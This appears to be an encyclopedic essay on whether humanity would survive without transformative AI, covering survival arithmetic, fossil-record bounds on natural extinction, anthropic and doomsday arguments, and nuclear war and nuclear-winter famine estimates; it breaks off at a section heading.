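# Would humanity survive without transformative AI? Civilisational and individual survival horizons

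## What it means for humanity to be default-alive

Humanity is default-alive if it will probably survive as long as present trends continue, without any new development to save it. People most often debate this claim about a world without transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme case of transformative AI is superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. A world without transformative AI would still face asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens, and the possible collapse or slow decline of civilisation.

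Even if humanity is default-alive as a species, nobody now living is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by reversing the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of those now living will die within a few decades. A species can outlast all its members because new ones are born. H.F., writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a future in which humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, AI never matters much, medicine lengthens life only modestly, and every person dies within about a century of being born. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought such a future undesirable or at least second-best,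 and H.F. asked why people could not simply accept it.

### From startups to civilisations

The phrase "default alive" comes from business. A company is default alive if it would reach profitability on the money it has left, assuming its expenses stay constant and its revenue keeps growing as it has over the last several months. Otherwise it is default dead. The startup investor Paul Graham (2015) writes that the first thing he wants to know about any company more than eight or nine months old is which of the two it is, but about half the founders he talks to don't know. The answer determines whether he and the founders can discuss ambitious new projects or must discuss how to save the company. Many founders never ask because they assume they can raise more money, and Graham advises them to state that assumption explicitly: "We're default dead, but we're counting on investors to save us."

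Part of this carries over to a civilisation. Graham's test projects the present course forward and leaves out any rescue that people merely hope for, which is new investment for a startup and transformative AI for humanity. The stakes for humanity are also closer to a founder's than to an investor's. Graham observes that venture capitalists can accept kill-or-cure strategies because they hold many companies, and gains from the winners cover losses on the others. Humanity has only one civilisation, as a founder has only one company.

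The analogy with startups is limited, first because humanity's prospects are harder to measure. A founder can take expenses, growth and cash from the company's accounts and put them into a calculator that Graham links to. Humanity is threatened by chance events, several of which have never happened, so the answer is a probability, and a disputed one. Second, AI is a riskier rescuer than an investor. An investor who says no leaves the company where it was, whereas AI might itself destroy the civilisation it was supposed to save. Third, a company that becomes profitable can pay its own way from then on, but nothing in human history obviously corresponds to that moment, because getting through one century safely does not make the next one safe.

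For this reason, "default-alive" needs two senses for humanity. Humanity is default-alive in the this-century sense if it is very likely to avoid extinction through 2100 without transformative AI. It is default-alive in the indefinite sense if its yearly risk falls fast enough to give it a substantial chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. The indefinite sense excludes natural endings, such as the Sun swelling into a red giant.

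Neither sense implies the other. A civilisation with a small, steady risk of extinction would easily count as default-alive in the first sense but would still eventually go extinct. One that faced a 30% risk of extinction this century and almost none afterwards would be default-alive only in the second. Some writers deny that humanity is default-alive in either sense. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* argues that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, and would be even if nobody had ever conceived of AI or built a nuclear weapon.

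### Kinds of disaster

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10% of the population within five years. A risk scale by Turchin and Denkenberger, summarised in Goff's review of the field, sets it at a billion deaths. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would far exceed both thresholds but leave about as many people alive as there were in 1960.

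Collapse is the loss of states, industry and large-scale trade over most of the world, in which some people survive. If governments, power grids and shipping stopped after a pandemic and the survivors lived by local farming, that would be a collapse whether it lasted twenty years or several generations.

Extinction is the death of all humans, for example if a pathogen reached every inhabited place and nobody was immune. Some forecasting studies use a slightly broader definition that also counts a population below 5,000 as extinct.

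The widest term is existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It excludes a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, which would be horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

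Bostrom's later classification, which Goff also sets out, lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, a long-lived civilisation never gets past a technological level far below what is possible. H.F.'s world of 10,000 quiet years might qualify. But if going without advanced AI were itself a catastrophe, humanity could not, by definition, be default-alive in the indefinite sense, whatever the evidence about wars or pathogens. Catastrophe here therefore means a loss that would leave humanity extinct or ruin its prospects in some comparably complete way, and it excludes the absence of AI itself.

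### The arithmetic of survival

The same mathematics describes the survival of a person and of a civilisation. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year of dying, or of existential catastrophe, given survival so far. To survive a long period, one has to survive every short interval within it, so the chances multiply. Over an interval of length Δt the chance of survival is about 1 − hΔt, and as the intervals shrink the product of all these terms approaches an exponential:

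S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Here S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, and H(t) is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up from now until t. H(t) can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it is close to the probability of failure by t.

If the hazard rate h is constant, H(t) is h times t. The mean lifetime is the area under the survival curve, which is 1/h. Bostrom uses this rule to estimate how long people would live if superintelligence produced medicine that kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year. If that rate stayed constant, they would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

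Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). A mean of 40 years corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. A civilisation with an illustrative hazard of 0.01% a year would have a mean lifetime of 10,000 years.

| Years from now | Person still alive (2.5% a year) | Civilisation still going (0.01% a year) |
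|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 90% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 37% |

With a constant hazard, 63% of lives end before the mean survival time, and the median is about 28 years for the person and 6,900 years for the civilisation.

The constant rate is also a simplification, and a crude one for people. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of a world population of 8.2 billion. The real annual hazard is therefore well under 2.5% for most people today, but it rises far above that in old age. This is why the table shows 8% of people still alive a century from now, when the true figure will be close to zero. Nobody knows whether a civilisation's hazard rises, falls or stays level with age.

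Hazards from separate causes add. If the person's 2.5% annual risk of death excludes the risk of dying along with everyone else, adding the civilisation's 0.01% annual risk raises the total to 2.51% and lowers mean remaining life from 40 years to about 39.8. On these numbers, eliminating all risk of human extinction would extend the average living person's life by about two months.

The illustrative civilisation also shows that a civilisation can be default-alive in one sense but not the other. Its chance of failing by the end of 2100 is about 0.7%, so it comfortably passes the this-century test. It fails the indefinite test because a constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit, and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. A civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite.

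### Three ways to be without transformative AI

A world might lack transformative AI because the technology proves impossible, because people deliberately refrain from building it, or because it arrives late, and that world's prospects depend partly on which reason applies. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom lists ways humanity might escape destruction by AI, two of which would also leave it without the technology. Progress might hit a technical obstacle before AI systems could overpower humanity, or decision makers might impose a moratorium, either permanently or until they had guarantees that it was safe to continue. Haggstrom also allows for mixtures, such as an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070.

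If transformative AI proves impossible, nobody has to enforce anything. States could go on much as they do now, and humanity would have to deal with every other threat without it.

Deliberately refusing to build transformative AI would be harder politically. A world that could keep every government and company from building a lucrative technology for centuries would have powers of coordination or surveillance that states now lack. It might well use those powers to control nuclear weapons and dangerous biology too, or it might abuse them, so risk estimates that assume today's institutions would not apply to it directly.

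If transformative AI is merely delayed, humanity only has to survive until it arrives. At the illustrative rates above, waiting from 2026 to 2070 would carry a 0.4% chance of civilisational catastrophe, and about two thirds of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Defining "default-alive" as surviving this century fits this case well, while defining it as surviving indefinitely has little bearing on it.

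Events in late 2026 have made refusing or delaying transformative AI a real possibility. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" but urged the industry to stop treating it as inevitable (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). US lawmakers had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence by September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By November, Anthropic was also delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*), though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

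These measures would leave existing AI in place. For instance, two academics interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* propose a halt of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones. The baseline for judging humanity's chances is therefore the world of 2026 with its current AI systems in use, including whatever help they give to medicine or to attackers. The comparison assumes that the changes these systems alone could bring would fall short of another industrial revolution, though their effect over several decades is uncertain.

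### Whose future counts

How much humanity's long future matters, compared with the short futures of people alive today, depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts the good of people who may come to exist. (Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a wider family of positions.) Suppose that humanity dies out painlessly in 2200. On the person-affecting view, almost nobody has lost anything, since everyone alive today would have been dead by then anyway, while the impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom argued from the impersonal view in an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste". The critical post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises the argument as saying that faster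 technology might at best save billions of lives, whereas extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have come later. Goff traces the priority that Bostrom gives to preventing extinction to two disputable premises: that wellbeing adds up across people, so that two equally happy lives are twice as good as one, and that happiness in the far future counts as much as happiness today. The person-affecting view can give some weight to the distant future without either premise, because many living people care about what happens after their deaths, and that concern can count among their interests.

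## What humanity's past says about its chances

Humans have always lived with asteroids, volcanoes and disease, and the species has survived. The track-record argument uses this survival to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the annual risk were high. The risk is therefore probably low, provided that it has not risen in the meantime. The argument does not rely on a list of known hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has yet identified.

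### How low the natural hazard must be

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant hazard rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species reasonably well, so the chance of surviving at least t years is e^(−μt). For each possible rate, they calculated the likelihood, which is the probability of humanity's actual survival record if that rate were true.

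The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. At a constant natural extinction rate of μ per year, the chance of a species lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ). That chance is 10% when μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, and one in a million when μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude with modest confidence that the natural extinction rate is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Using an earlier date for humanity's origin lowers both bounds.

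| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly hazard with 10% likelihood | Yearly hazard with one-in-a-million likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

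A 10% likelihood is different from a 10% probability that the true rate is that high, because the probability also depends on what one believed before looking at the record. Still, both bounds imply a low risk of natural extinction this century. Even a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year would give a 0.5% chance of it by the end of 2100, and a hazard of 1 in 87,000 would give less than 0.1%.

The lowest bound is also the least secure, because it relies on the two-million-year record of *Homo*, which is a lineage rather than a single species. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out while the genus continued. A later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), nonetheless cites this bound, 1 in 870,000, as the upper limit on humanity's natural hazard.

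The fossil records of mammals and of human relatives provide a check, and both suggest extinction rates well below 1 in 87,000 a year. Estimates of the typical rate for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Another estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4 per million. Human relatives seem to have died out somewhat faster. Their species lasted a median of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in it, and *Homo sapiens* may have driven some of them to extinction. Humans also have a wide range, large numbers and a varied diet, which tend to protect a species, although large bodies and long generations sometimes go with higher risk.

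### Asteroids, volcanoes and disease

The bounds would be wrong if some known hazard usually killed everyone and struck more often than the bounds allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often the main candidate hazards occur.

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 years (older estimate: 1.1 million) |
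| Flood basalt, a vast and prolonged outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Few of these events would kill everyone. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphates to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years.

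Astronomers can also look for the asteroids themselves, and had found 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by November 2025, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). The agency is confident that these include the vast majority of those over 1 km across, which could cause global damage. Searches have found only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth*. Grav (2023) similarly estimated that the catalogue was about 38% complete for objects larger than 140 metres. Most of the undiscovered asteroids could devastate a region but not end the species.

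Supervolcanic eruptions come closest to the bounds, at one every 17,000 years. That interval is far shorter than 87,000 years and slightly longer than the most conservative bound of 14,000. The rate therefore falls just within the conservative bound, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it exceeds it. But at that rate, humans have survived about a dozen such eruptions in the last 200,000 years. If each had had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 1 in 4,000.

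The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it reduced humanity to a small population, but the evidence is disputed. Lake sediments in East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, at least when averaged over decades, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most species of great ape show no collapse in numbers at the time either.

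The extinction risk from natural disease is harder to bound, because the conditions for the spread of disease have changed. A pathogen that would once have wiped out one isolated population can now travel by air. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for natural disease to pose a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction today, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold on their most conservative bound, and 870-fold on their most optimistic one. The record does not rule out such an increase, but a claim that it has happened needs evidence from modern conditions.

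### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Any species that studies its own history will find that it has survived so far. Some researchers conclude that this record makes the world look safer than it is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. Observers cannot find in their own past any catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a Toba-sized eruption that has an even chance of occurring in a given million years and that humans survive one time in ten. Half of all possible histories then contain no eruption, 5% contain an eruption that humans survive, and 45% contain an eruption that kills everyone. Among the histories in which humans still exist, 5 in 55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. Observers who took 1 in 11 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier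 the event, the larger this factor, so Ćirković and colleagues argue that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, and proposed a bound on how often they occur that was designed to avoid the bias.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their result against this objection. They added a step, such as the origin of language or science, that humans had to reach before they could study their past. In the simplest model, this step occurs by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds rise by less than a factor of two however low that rate is. If extinction were very likely in any given millennium, the few species that reached this step would have done so quickly and would have short histories, so a long history is still evidence of low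 extinction risk.

The bounds fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. Every observer would then find a long past, whatever the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because it allows for luck in surviving but not in how soon the step happens. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept some chance that science could have arisen much earlier. The timing of human development does not look fixed either. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

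In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that even this small correction is a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth from Mars, where she faces no danger. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but both now know the same things about Earth's history, so they should estimate the same risk. Survivors tend to find fewer past disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. In Thomas's analysis, these two effects cancel.

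The same reasoning applies to the 200,000-year record. In their test, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take as given that humans became observers before dying out, and then consider what the length of the record adds. Thomas objects that this fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. With all the evidence included, the likelihood of a rate μ is e^(−μt) multiplied by the probability that observers would have arisen by now, given survival. That probability does not depend on μ, so the original bounds hold even in the fixed-time model.

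*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion using a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, swapping guns for the next round would be as good as keeping the same one, yet almost everyone who swaps will die. One commenter defended the anthropic shadow by arguing that observers can only sample worlds in which they survived, but later disowned the argument.

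Thomas has the better case, because the player who treats survival as evidence lives longer. The dispute makes little difference to the bounds unless one accepts the fixed-time model and rejects Thomas's reply. The extinction rates of other mammals support the same conclusion and are much less affected by the bias, since humans could have evolved and studied those species whether or not they died out.

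### Predicting the end from our place in history

A second family of arguments starts from the same record but predicts a limited future. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumed that the moment at which we observe our species is not special. If so, there is a 95% chance that the present falls within the middle 95% of humanity's lifetime. At the start of that stretch, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The range includes the average lifetime of a mammal species, which Gott puts at two million years.

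More generally, the chance that the future will last more than Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Applied to the 74 years left until the end of 2100, the rule gives about a 0.04% chance that humanity will end first, which supports the view that humanity is default-alive this century. The long-term outlook is worse. The implied hazard falls as the species ages, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and the chance of lasting another ten million years is 2%.

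In *Space Longevity*, Gott later tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his earlier paper appeared. The 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. This is good evidence that the rule works across many cases when we know only how long each has lasted so far. It is weaker evidence for applying the rule to a single case we know more about, such as a president who is dying.

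The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, counts people instead of years. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets it out with the following numbers before rejecting it:

1. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 60-billionth.
2. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion.
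3. Each person should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who ever exist. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption. The chance of having any particular birth rank is then one divided by the total, so being the 60-billionth human is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion.
4. By Bayes's rule, each person should therefore multiply the odds of the smaller total by 1,000.

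Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 10% chance should end up 99% confident in it, and someone who gave it 1% should end up 91% confident. At roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in about a thousand years.

Counting people makes the outlook far worse than counting years, because so many of the people who have ever lived were born recently. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the doomsday argument and puts the annual risk of catastrophe above 0.2%. Gott's rule gives about the same figure when applied to births, since 130 million births a year is 0.2% of 60 billion past births. If that rate continued, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100 would be about 14%. The rule gives a current annual risk of 1 in 200,000 when applied to years, roughly 400 times lower. The premise that we are typical does not determine whether to count people or years.

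### Replies to the doomsday argument

The most common reply to the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people. Olum illustrates it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By the reasoning of the doomsday argument, you should be 99% confident that the coin landed heads. Olum answers that before you saw your room number, you should have favoured tails by 100 to 1, because there were 100 times as many people you might have been. Seeing the low number then brings the odds back to even. For humanity, the extra people multiply the odds of the larger total by 1,000 and our early birth rank divides them by 1,000, so the ordinary estimate of the risk is unchanged.

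This reply favours any theory on which the universe contains more observers, however weak the other evidence for it. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give an example using a related method, in which a prisoner who knows nothing of astronomy could become 99.9% sure, merely from existing, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They keep the doomsday argument's penalty on large totals and reject the factor that would cancel it, because a person's evidence includes an exact birth rank, and only one human can have that rank however many follow. But they regard the penalty as modest, and strong independent evidence about the future could outweigh it. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, also finds the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive.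 *The Noonday Argument* (2021), however, objects that the doomsday argument is presumptuous too, since it yields extreme certainty about a distant future that nobody has observed.

Critics also ask who belongs to the reference class, the group from which each person is supposedly drawn. It might include only *Homo sapiens*, or also earlier humans, or anyone capable of understanding the argument. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal argues that this choice could easily change the resulting probabilities tenfold. If descendants with computers implanted in their brains fell outside the class, the class could end without anyone dying. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice makes no difference to a given question as long as the class is large enough to cover it. They accept that a broader class gives a longer forecast,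 but that forecast applies to the broader group.

Another objection is that the doomsday argument distorts ordinary chances. Olum describes a gambler who will fund space colonies if she wins on a throw of fair dice. Her win would lead to many more people, so the argument implies that she is less likely to win than the normal odds for the dice. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, counters the argument by developing the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know. On this view, someone who knew the physical chance of extinction would have no reason to adjust their confidence for birth rank.

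Philosophers still disagree about the doomsday argument. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) describes a successor that avoids what he considers the original's crucial flaw. It starts from the premise that we are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever exist, though he does not think it forces us to expect an early end. But doomsday reasoning is a poor guide to the hazard, because its answer changes 400-fold depending on whether one counts births or years. Even its defenders need a prior estimate of the risk, which must come from studying actual threats.

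### Dangers without a long record

The bounds on natural extinction risk apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. They do not cover nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or industrial climate change, which earlier humans never faced. Some natural events have also become more dangerous because of human technology. For example, a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

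Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones, though they admit this judgement is more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower figure would imply a 1-in-3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most conservative bound on natural extinction risk.

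Humanity's survival since 1945 adds little reassurance. The calculation that put the annual risk of extinction below 1 in 87,000, based on a 200,000-year record, puts it only below about 1 in 35 when based on an 81-year record. If the risk had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving those 81 years. If that risk continued, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of reaching the end of 2100.

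## Nuclear war as a threat to survival

The record since 1945 is so short that any estimate of the risk from nuclear war must also draw on other evidence. Nuclear war would end the human species only if states fought a large one, its effects killed people far from the targets, and nobody anywhere survived the aftermath. Forecasters have estimated the chance of war, and climate and crop scientists have modelled the deaths. The arguments for expecting survivors are mostly about geography and food.

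### How likely a large nuclear war is

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but people derive different base rates from this record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters to estimate nuclear and other risks up to 2100, and collected their reasoning. The most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the two bombings killed far less than the 10% of humanity required to count as one. Some forecasters instead counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Others excluded the 1945 bombings as the product of a world war, and also got zero. One team observed that such choices could change the final estimate tenfold or more.

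Going 81 years without a nuclear war is compatible with a substantial risk. Some forecasters applied the rule of three, which puts the yearly chance of an event below 3/n after n years without one, or below 3.7% after 81 years. The rule works like the bounds on natural extinction, but sets the limit at the yearly chance that would give that many years without an event a 5% likelihood. The anthropic shadow does not affect this estimate, since even the worst nuclear wars that scientists have modelled would leave survivors to remember them.

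Near misses may provide some further evidence, but the risk they imply depends on how likely each was to end in war. In 1983, for instance, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Some forecasters have listed such incidents and given each a probability of ending in war. If there were ten in 80 years, and each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk averages 1.25% a year. If each had a 1% chance, it averages 0.125%. The absence of war hardly helps to decide between these figures, because the chance of getting through all ten without war is 35% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower. It does count against a probability near 50% per incident, because the chance of avoiding war all ten times would then have been about 1 in 1,000.

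Near misses show that a false alarm or an escalating crisis could start a nuclear war that no leader wants. People can disagree about how close each one came to war, because the same incident can look like luck or like a safeguard that worked. Governments may also have kept other incidents secret.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the same institute, is the largest survey of specialists. It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public. Spread evenly over the period, 5% is about 0.25% a year and 1% is about 0.05%. If those rates held until the end of 2100, the chance of such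 a war would be about 17% on the experts' figure and 4% on the superforecasters'.

Specialists have given much higher figures before. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 experts on non-proliferation and security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence that they overestimated the risk, since an event with a 20% chance doesn't happen four times in five. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two quantitative models in which the chance of full-scale nuclear war is about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of one by the end of 2100 would be 52%. This is a reasonable upper value for a calculation, but it is well above the estimates from the superforecasters and the experts in the later survey.

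The forecasts also depend heavily on events. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Fighting between Russia and NATO was considered much less likely, but was expected to triple the risk. The experts expected six policies to halve the risk if adopted together. One of the policies they favoured most was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, but they gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. Most respondents lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

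Arms control has weakened since that survey. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). States had 4,012 warheads on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert.

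The total is still far below the 1980s peak of more than 70,000 warheads, but SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse in the coming years. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both governments took steps to avoid escalation. These developments are a reason to lean towards the experts' estimate over the superforecasters', but nobody can say by how much.

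### From burning cities to famine

Explosions alone would not bring humanity close to extinction. In the largest war described below, in which 4,400 warheads hit cities in seven countries, the blasts and fires kill 360 million people, about 5% of the population at the time. The forecasts of billions of deaths come from nuclear winter, a sudden cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, traces how this could happen:

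1. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends it up in a single column.
2. The column carries soot upwards. In the lower atmosphere, or troposphere, rain and other processes remove most smoke within about a week. In the stratosphere, which begins somewhere between 7 and 20 km up depending on latitude, there is almost no rain and smoke can last for years.
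3. Soot that gets high enough can lift itself further, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 km in this way between January and March 2020.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines.
5. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail, while countries that normally export food may keep it for themselves.

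In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated deaths from famine after a nuclear war, using scenarios that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* quotes their headline figures of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

| War | Warheads on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
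|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

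If a nuclear war put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the calories from the world's main crops would fall by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes the fall would reach 50%, and with 150 million tonnes it would reach about 90% in the third and fourth years. The climate effects would last about a decade.

To estimate deaths from lost harvests, Xia and colleagues had to assume how people would react. For the figures in the table, they assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible the minimum they need to live. They used the 2010 population, which was 6.7 billion in the countries studied, so in the worst case about 80% of humanity would starve.

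The death toll would depend heavily on how people responded. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would grow enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across borders. Countries that had just been through a nuclear war would be unlikely to manage this. But some trade would probably survive a regional war, and any that did would keep deaths below the figures in the table.

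### Whether the soot would rise high enough

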